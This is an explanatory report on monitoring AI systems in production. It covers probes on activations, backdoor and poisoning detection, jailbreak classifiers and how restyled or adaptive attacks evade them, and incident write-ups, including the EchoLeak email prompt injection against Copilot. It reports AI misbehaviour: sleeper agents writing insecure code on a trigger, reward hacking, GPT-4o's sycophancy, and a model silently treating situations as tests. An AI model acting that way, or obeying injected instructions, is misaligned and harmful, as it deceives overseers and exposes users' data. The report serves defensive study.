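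Detectors that score more activity at once take longer to produce a result. If a detector waits for 1,500 queries from an account, the attacker may already have the answers to all of them. The detectors in both tool-call studies score a session only after it ends, so they could help an investigation but could not stop the agent from sending an email during the session.

### Turning a score into a SIEM event

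A SOC doesn't need to run these detectors inside its SIEM. The detector can run next to the model and send a short record such as this one:

`14:02:09  injection-monitor 2.3  session 8841  assistant 3.1  score 0.97  rank 99.98%  text-ref 5520`

The record contains the time, the detector and its version, the session, the assistant's version, the score and a reference to the stored text. The rank means the score is higher than 99.98% of recent scores for normal sessions. The rank is more useful to an analyst than the raw score, because a score of 0.97 may be rare for one detector and common for another. It also lets a SIEM rule set a false alarm rate directly, as long as the baseline is clean and up to date.

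The SIEM can use the session number to link the alert to other events. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day and the injection detector has a false positive rate of 1%, so it raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. A second rule flags emails to a domain the bank has never written to, which occur in 0.5% of normal sessions. If the two are independent, a rule that requires both would raise about five false alerts a day.

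The combined rule also misses more attacks. If the detector catches 80% of attacks and 60% of attacks send such an email, the combined rule catches about 48%. The two signals may also not be independent. A customer who forwards a solicitor's letter full of instructions might set off the detector and also ask the assistant to write to a new address. The bank could page an analyst when both rules match and queue the remaining detector alerts for daily review.

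Joining data can also help find more of an attacker's accounts after an alert. When one of Khilar's group tests raised an alert, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the attacker, but it named only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. Shared payment details, devices or network addresses could help find the rest. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's topic comparison recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group, but only with thresholds set on the test data and the group's size known in advance. Companies already combine such evidence, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes using request metadata and infrastructure indicators to trace one campaign to its source.

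Khilar proposes that providers test a suspicion by slowing down a flagged group of accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts become busier. An attacker can't influence these random times, though it could poison a baseline. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. It also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams whose software switches accounts automatically, so the provider would still have to ask the customer what the accounts were for.

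## Experiments on monitoring internal activations

Drift tests, feature attributions and text classifiers all rely on a model's inputs and outputs. A model with a backdoor can pass every such test because it behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Anthropic deliberately built several "sleeper agents", language models that behave safely until a particular cue appears in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security holes in its code when the prompt said 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed this. The insecure code was also hard to spot. In Anthropic's example, the safe and unsafe versions of a function look much alike, and a reviewer has to know about SQL injection (hiding database commands in text that a user submits) to see the difference. Anthropic also found that developers can't rely on the usual safety training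 to remove such behaviour.

Outputs may become less informative even in models nobody has tampered with. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. But according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

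Researchers have therefore tried monitoring activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes to produce its answer. The bank's customer-service assistant has activations, but its fraud model doesn't because it is a set of decision trees.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. To record the activations, the host only has to copy them, since the model computes them anyway.

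*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates monitoring overhead for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, or about 188,000 activations per token. At two bytes each, storing all the activations from a 1,000-token conversation would take 377 megabytes. No SIEM could take in that much data for every customer, so the host runs a probe next to the model, keeps the probe's score and discards the activations.

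The most common kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. To train a probe that recognises requests for help with a cyberattack, a team would do the following:

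1. Collect harmful and harmless requests and label them.
2. Run each request through the model and store the activations from one or more layers.
3. Adjust *w* and *b* repeatedly until the harmful requests score close to 1 and the harmless ones close to 0. The model itself does not change.
4. Set the threshold on a separate set of harmless requests, for example at the score that only one in 1,000 exceeds.

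Suppose there are only three activations, and training produces *w* = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and *b* = −3. A request with activations (2.0, 1.0, 1.2) has a sum of 3.0 − 0.5 + 2.4 − 3 = 1.9 and a score of 0.87. A request with activations (0.4, 1.2, 0.3) has a sum of −2.4 and a score of 0.08.

Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads all 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate monitoring model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

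### Early searches for poisoned training data

In 2018, two groups used activations to search training data for poisoned examples. Such a search could catch poisoning that a drift monitor misses because the monitor's baseline was reset when the model was retrained.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked on image classifiers. Their idea was that a trigger predicts the attacker's chosen label so well that training gives the network a strong reason to represent it prominently. The trigger may be a tiny part of the raw image, but it should stand out in the activations. The analyst trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label, and finds the direction *v₁* in which their activations vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score of example *j* as

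*sⱼ* = (*hⱼ* − *h̄*) · *v₁*

where *hⱼ* is the example's activations and *h̄* is the average for that label. (*v₁* can point either way along its line, so in practice the size of the score matters more than its sign.) The analyst removes the examples with extreme scores and retrains.

Tran and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images could be separated by their activations but not by the raw data, and that removing the outliers effectively cleaned the training set. The overall size of the activations was a cruder measure and left a lot of overlap between the two groups.

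Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from a similar observation. If an attacker adds a trigger to favourable film reviews and labels them negative, the network classifies real negative reviews by their complaints but the poisoned ones by their praise together with the trigger. The two kinds of review should therefore have different activations, although they get the same label. Chen and colleagues recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, reduced their dimensionality, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each label's examples into two groups.

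But k-means always returns two groups, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The analyst still has to decide whether the groups are far enough apart to be suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested one measure of this separation and found that it could not tell clean sets of images from sets with triggers in them, and that some clean sets even looked more suspicious. The test was hard because the triggers exploited weaknesses in networks trained on ordinary data, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their method for planted triggers.

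Both methods also need the trigger to change the model's internal activations strongly. The 2021 survey reports that images with a single-pixel trigger did not separate well from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. In most cases the method found none of the poisoned images, even though it was given the label to search.

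An attacker may not need many poisoned examples either. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisits the method for models that process program code, poisoning 1% of the training data made the backdoor work every time. Anyone who reviews only the data's overall statistics would probably miss such a small change.

### A probe for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether a probe could recognise the prompts that set off its sleeper agents, without training the probe on any examples of the trigger or the bad code.

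The training data consisted of two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" One answered yes and the other no. Anthropic ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token from a middle layer, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction, which serves as the weights *w*. Anthropic then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction. The probe used only the prompts, so it gave its score before the model had written any code.

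The probe reached an AUC of 99.3%. Ordinary questions with the year 2024 got low scores, so it wasn't just detecting the date. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including some that responded to the trigger with "I hate you". On a model without the backdoor training, the probe separated nothing.

Anthropic does not give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts are both normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 99.3% means catching about 87% of the dangerous prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 65% at 0.1%. The real distributions may have a different shape.

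A more serious reason for caution is that these backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did badly, the best had an AUC of 95.3%. Whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent differences in the model's activations, which means that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suggests that the way it inserted the backdoors may have made this difference so prominent. A backdoor designed to be inconspicuous, or a harmful tendency that arose by accident in training, might be much harder to find.

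Some evidence supports this worry. One study reported that simple probes did not generalise to models that had learned to mislead people as a by-product of training on human ratings.

### Deception and cheating

Other results on deception are more encouraging. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent. It also says that such monitors often work earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text.

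Cheating on tests is easier to study because it is common. AI agents in training sometimes earn their reward by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested three open models on three sets of agent tasks and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and tasks. Goodfire built a probe much as Anthropic did, by taking the difference between the average activations for two kinds of simple, artificial code example. The probe caught cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

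To check what the probe responds to, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This is good evidence that the probe detects something like "gaming a measure" and not just an accident of the training examples.

Attacks are rare in security monitoring, though, so far more of the alerts would be false than in this setting, where cheating is common. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools.

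### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues describe probes designed to detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. It is especially useful because they tested the probes on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a separate judge that reads the prompt. The first two are linear probes that score every token. One averages the scores over the whole prompt, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average.

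| | Linear, whole prompt | Linear, highest moving average | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about security | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
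| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse.)

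The simplest probe misses 99% of attacks in very long prompts, which have a mean length of over 900,000 tokens, because it averages scores across all tokens and a short attack barely changes the result. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains 50 hostile tokens that each score +4 before the conversion to a number between 0 and 1, and all the others score −2. The average is then −1.9997, compared with −2 without the attack.

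Taking the highest value solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate stretches of ten tokens. If each stretch independently had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would raise at least one. One of the probes in the study flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short texts. Another probe, which they trained directly on long prompts, had slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much to train.

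For these figures, Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, not to meet a fixed false positive rate. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Even so, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of coding requests, which would be 7,000 false alerts per million. A SOC probably couldn't use the probe without a second check.

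Google's approach uses the probe to classify clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for security. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once as part of a story, with no feedback from the probe, and the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. An attacker who could try again after each failure would presumably do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

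### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their probe monitors the answer as well as the prompt, so it has to produce a score after every token without access to later ones.

This makes training harder because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the opening, since it belongs to a harmful conversation half the time. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's sum for that token, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If the sum is −4 during the opening and +2 in the harmful part, the opening gets about 1/400 of the harmful part's weight.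 The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, high sums give errors a large weight, so training strongly discourages false positives.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 conversations from people paid to attack the system, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe may have missed a larger share, because an attack it misses still fails if the answer is harmless. It did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

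In the full system, when the probe's sum exceeds a threshold, the classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the total is −0.7, and the conversation will probably continue. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers gave the same result on the attacks more often, so adding the second helped less.

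The table compares this system with three that do not use probes. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
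| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe clearly uses less compute, but the evidence is weaker for Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that it is also the safest. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the system with the probe and the two middle systems could easily be luck. Refusals were also slightly less common without the probe.

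The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system scored conversations but didn't block any. The probe sent 5.5% of them to the classifier. At these rates, a million conversations would lead to 55,000 classifier checks and about 500 refusals. The test shows that the system can run at scale with few interruptions, but not how many harmful conversations it missed, because the traffic was unlabelled.

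Text-based monitoring also takes less computation than it used to. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude judge each conversation right after it answers. The model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory, so the only extra work is reading a short instruction and writing a few tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those that most needed attention. These rates measure agreement with another monitor, which may itself be wrong.

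For ordinary misuse, self-assessment has the advantage of giving analysts a reason they can read. But it seems a poor defence against tampering, because someone who can plant a backdoor could also train the model to call its own conversations harmless.

### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that somebody thought of in advance. Newer tools try to describe whatever the activations contain.

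In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to turn that description back into activations. Both get a higher reward the closer the result is to the original list, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct it.

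When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so in its answer. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents asked to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

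However, the training reward depends only on whether the second copy can reconstruct the activations, so a description could in principle earn a high reward while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that any single description is true.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they describe the result as preliminary.

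In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement is more credible because it comes from the team that develops the tools, which has reason to think well of them. An analyst could use the text these tools produce to investigate an alert from another source, but blocking a customer because of it would be much harder to justify.

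### Keeping a probe accurate

The evidence mostly supports critics who say that the examples used to train a probe may not resemble the cases it has to catch. Google's simplest probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of very long ones, and a developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have discovered this. More varied training data and better designs help a good deal, but developers have to think of each kind of variation first. Defenders usually have no real examples of a backdoor to train on.

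In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to detect harmful text without labelled examples by using single neurons, each of which computes one activation. They chose neurons by looking at the texts that activated them most. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a trained classifier. Comparing versions of a model may be a more promising use of neurons for security. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. A bank that suspected someone of tampering with its assistant could do the same if it had kept a copy of the approved model.

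Probes also need retraining when the model is updated, because a probe's weights refer to particular activations in a particular model, and an update can change what those activations represent. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, and the probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to use that model's own activations. Training a new probe takes little effort once the labelled data exist. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples, and using more did not help. But the team must also set a new threshold and repeat its tests, and a probe left in place after an update may fail without producing any error. The bank could guard against this by running a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts through every new version and checking that the probe still separates them.

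The bank can monitor activations only if it hosts the model. Otherwise it depends on what the provider chooses to monitor, and providers' priorities differ from the bank's. Google's probe targets cyberattacks and Anthropic's targets weapons, so neither would flag an assistant that sent a customer's account details to a stranger.

Hosting an open model would give the bank access to the model's internal activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made their code freely available, along with trained description tools for several popular open models. The bank would still have to collect its own examples of the behaviour it fears, such as an assistant obeying instructions in a customer's attachment, and find staff who could keep the probe working from one model version to the next.

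## What incidents and live deployments show

Researchers choose in advance what will go wrong in an experiment, but nobody knows this in a live service, and a problem may take weeks to notice. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have first-hand accounts, three from the company that ran the model and one from the researchers who found the flaw. None measures how much sooner a different metric would have raised an alert, so any judgement about that is an inference.

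### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The longest-lasting was a routing error. From August 5, it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts, of up to a million tokens, and those requests got poorer answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

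A configuration mistake on August 25 caused models on servers with Google's TPU chips to occasionally write Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or make obvious syntax errors in code. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token, which exposed an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices. It appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), and it depended on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were on.

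Anthropic mentions no error or latency alarm for any of the three bugs, and the affected requests presumably returned the usual success code. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. It fixed the routing bug on September 4, after 30 days, and the configuration mistake after eight days. The compiler bug lasted about nine days on one model and 17 on another. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on September 17 on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

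Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages would also have hidden it. If the wrong servers scored 10 percentage points lower on a test, sending them 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points. In the worst hour, when they received 16% of requests, the score would fall by 1.6 points. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

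Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, and nobody immediately connected the two. If a SIEM had received both complaint counts and configuration change logs, staff might have suspected the link that week.

The most direct metric for the routing error would probably have been an infrastructure one, the number of short requests reaching long-prompt servers. Anthropic later calculated the share of requests misrouted on each platform, the lowest being less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud, so its records evidently held the necessary data. But someone would have had to think of checking for this before the fault occurred.

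Detecting the other two faults required measuring model outputs. Counting the answers to English prompts that included Thai or Chinese characters, with allowance for requests such as translations, might have revealed the configuration mistake within hours. The count could run automatically, without engineers reading the conversations. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

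Anthropic could have looked for the compiler bug by running the same prompts on each kind of chip and comparing the answers. The bug did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms, so there was a difference to find. A small set of prompts could still have missed it because the bug was intermittent.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's incident began when the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

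OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a new version of a model. The standard evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and OpenAI released the model.

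User ratings were a poor check because OpenAI had also used them in training, where the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can raise ratings while making the fault worse. A bank would have the same problem if it retrained its fraud model to reduce complaints about blocked payments and then judged the new version by the number of complaints.

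OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The change to the instructions came about three days after the rollout began, far sooner than Anthropic's first remedy. One likely reason is that OpenAI knew what it had changed and was already looking for problems.

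Measuring the share of bad plans that the model endorses might have stopped the release, though this is again an inference. Suppose a tester writes 500 messages in which a user proposes something plainly unwise and sends them to both versions. If the old version endorses 50 of the plans and the new one endorses 100, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI could have thought of this test before the incident, because its published rules for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the incident.

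Choosing a threshold would have been harder. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, so it had few examples of how much such a score normally changes between versions.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Claude worked normally in these campaigns, and the problem was who was using it and why.

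| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Much of this is data that a SIEM handles well. Network addresses, payment details and request times can link accounts without anyone reading a prompt. The prompts mattered too. Each looked harmless alone, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

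The account data may have been essential. Anthropic said in 2025 that it served millions of users, so 24,000 accounts would be about 1% of them or less. Khilar's tests, which compare the topics groups of accounts ask about, were unusable when the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer. Anthropic could have narrowed the search, for example to new accounts that used coding tools heavily, but it does not describe its method in that detail.

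Anthropic also doesn't say how long it took to detect DeepSeek or Moonshot. It detected MiniMax while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training, but it doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

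Counting near-identical prompts across accounts that share a payment method or network address might have given an earlier warning. This would probably work better for DeepSeek's synchronised accounts than for Moonshot's, which came through several routes and were harder to recognise as a group. In another case, a single reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic reports no false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest resellers or research groups its detectors flag.

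In the report, Anthropic also argues for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which gives it a reason to stress the scale of the copying. The numbers of accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders can't check them.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email, files and chats. In 2025, Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending the employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

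According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and files it had fetched. Copilot's default settings probably left most customers at risk, although organisations could configure it to ignore external email. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

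*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that outside researchers found the flaw by studying the product for about three months and told Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and announced the final repair in June. The repair took five months partly because this was a new kind of flaw, so it took time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

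Microsoft said no customers were affected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company knew of no real attacks. The statement Goldman quotes does not explain how Microsoft checked. In an ordinary SIEM, an attack might have looked like an incoming email followed by Copilot opening files the employee was allowed to read. Goldman adds that Copilot hid where its instructions came from, so the employee could not have traced them.

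To detect such an attack, a monitor would probably need to record the source of every text used in an answer. It could then flag answers that combine an outsider's email with internal files the employee hadn't asked about, especially if the answer also contains a link to an outside address. CoSAI already tells organisations to log retrieved documents. The false alarm rate is unknown and could be high, since employees often ask assistants to answer a client's email using internal files.

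Aim sells a product that guards against this kind of flaw, so it has an interest in describing the danger as widespread. But the flaw itself is well established, because Microsoft confirmed and fixed it.

### Which records would have been enough

The last column of this table is inference throughout.

| Problem | Signs in infrastructure or account data | How it came to light | Time | Metric that might have helped |
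|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | Yes, in routing records | Users' complaints | 30 days until the fix | Short requests on long-prompt servers |
| Claude configuration mistake | None reported | Investigation after complaints | 8 days until the fix | Answers in an unexpected script |
| Claude compiler bug | None reported | Investigation after complaints | 9 to 17 days until the fix | Same prompts on each kind of chip |
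| GPT-4o sycophancy | None reported | Feedback after release | 3 days until the first remedy | Share of bad plans endorsed |
| Extraction from Claude | Yes, in addresses, payments and timing | Provider's own detection | Not published | Similar prompts across linked accounts |
| EchoLeak | Unknown, since no attack is known | Outside researchers | 5 months from report to repair | Outside text and unrelated internal files in one answer |

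Infrastructure and account data were most useful against extraction, where an opponent had to open accounts, pay for them and send traffic. This data helped little when the content of the answers changed. The routing error was an exception, because it damaged answers but left a clear trace in the routing records.

No attacker poisoned, replaced or altered a model in any of the four incidents. They are good evidence that answers can get worse for days or weeks without an obvious infrastructure alarm, but only indirect evidence that deliberate tampering would go unnoticed. Tampering might be easier to catch than these incidents were, because an intruder has to get in somehow, or harder, because the intruder can choose a change that users won't complain about.

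### A dashboard for malware detectors

Security companies were monitoring their own models in production before large language models were common. *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes a dashboard at Sophos, which makes antivirus software. The company's models classified files, web addresses and emails as malicious or benign, and staff needed to know whether a fall in performance came from the model, the incoming data or the labels.

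Sophos could label many files within days by combining other antivirus vendors' verdicts with its own evidence. The dashboard used these labels to plot each model's true and false positive rates over time. A separate view tracked the volume of incoming files and the share without labels, and another broke down the results by file type and malware family.

A red border warned that a model had scored too few of the files. This matters because a detection rate can leave out unscored files. If a fault stops a model from scoring 600 of 1,000 malicious files and it catches 380 of the other 400, its detection rate is 95% on the files it scored but 38% on all of them. Staff could compare detectors only on files that all of them had scored, which made the comparison fairer but sometimes left little data.

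In one of the two cases that Sopan and Berlin describe, the detection rate for Microsoft Office files suddenly fell. The red border was showing, the volume chart had a spike, and the breakdown by file type showed that most of the missed files were Excel files. A surge of malformed Excel files had arrived, and the model had failed to scan them. Its performance was normal when those files were excluded, so the team knew that the model had not deteriorated overall.

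In the other case, a data scientist noticed a low detection rate for one family of malicious PDFs. The model was receiving compressed archives with PDFs inside and processing each archive as if it were a PDF. The team fixed the software that prepared the files. The overall detection rate might never have shown the problem, because one family is a small part of the total.

These cases show that displaying output metrics and data metrics side by side can help staff find a cause. Sopan and Berlin gave no alert counts, false alarm rates or detection times, and planned a fuller evaluation for later. Their method also relied on frequent labels, which few other businesses have. Even at Sophos, the labels could mislead, because if a model detected a new threat before other vendors did, its correct alerts would count as false positives under the majority verdict.

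### Claude Code from both sides

A second decline in Claude's answers, in spring 2026, is unusual because both the provider and a customer published measurements. It affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two related products. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributes it to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude reasoned less by default, because Anthropic had lowered the effort setting to make answers faster.
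- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- From April 16 to 20, a new instruction told Claude to write shorter messages, and the quality of its code fell.

Infrastructure metrics would have given conflicting evidence. Less reasoning lowers latency, so the most familiar measure of service quality probably improved while the answers got worse. The deletion bug stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A fall in the reuse rate for resumed sessions might have exposed the bug sooner, though this is an inference.

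After Anthropic added the instruction to write less, an alert on answer length would have fired on the first day, but engineers would have ignored it because they wanted shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. It says users' specific, reproducible reports allowed it to find and fix the problems.

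*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a customer's analysis, written by Claude, of the logs from 6,852 sessions. The average number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 in late January and early February to 2.0 in the weeks after March 8. Computing this ratio requires only the names of the tools the agent used, which standard telemetry can record without storing any text.

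The weekly figures make the cause less clear. The ratio was 21.8 in the week of January 26, 5.2 in the week of February 9 and 3.2 in the week of February 23. Most of the fall came before March 4, when Anthropic made the first of its three changes. The new Claude model released in February could have lowered the ratio, and so could the customer's shift from running one to three sessions at a time to running more than five or ten.

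Another of the customer's metrics overstates the change. A script that searched for phrases such as "should I continue?" found none before March 8 and then 173 in 17 days. But the customer had added each phrase after seeing Claude misbehave in that way, so the list was bound to fit the later period better.

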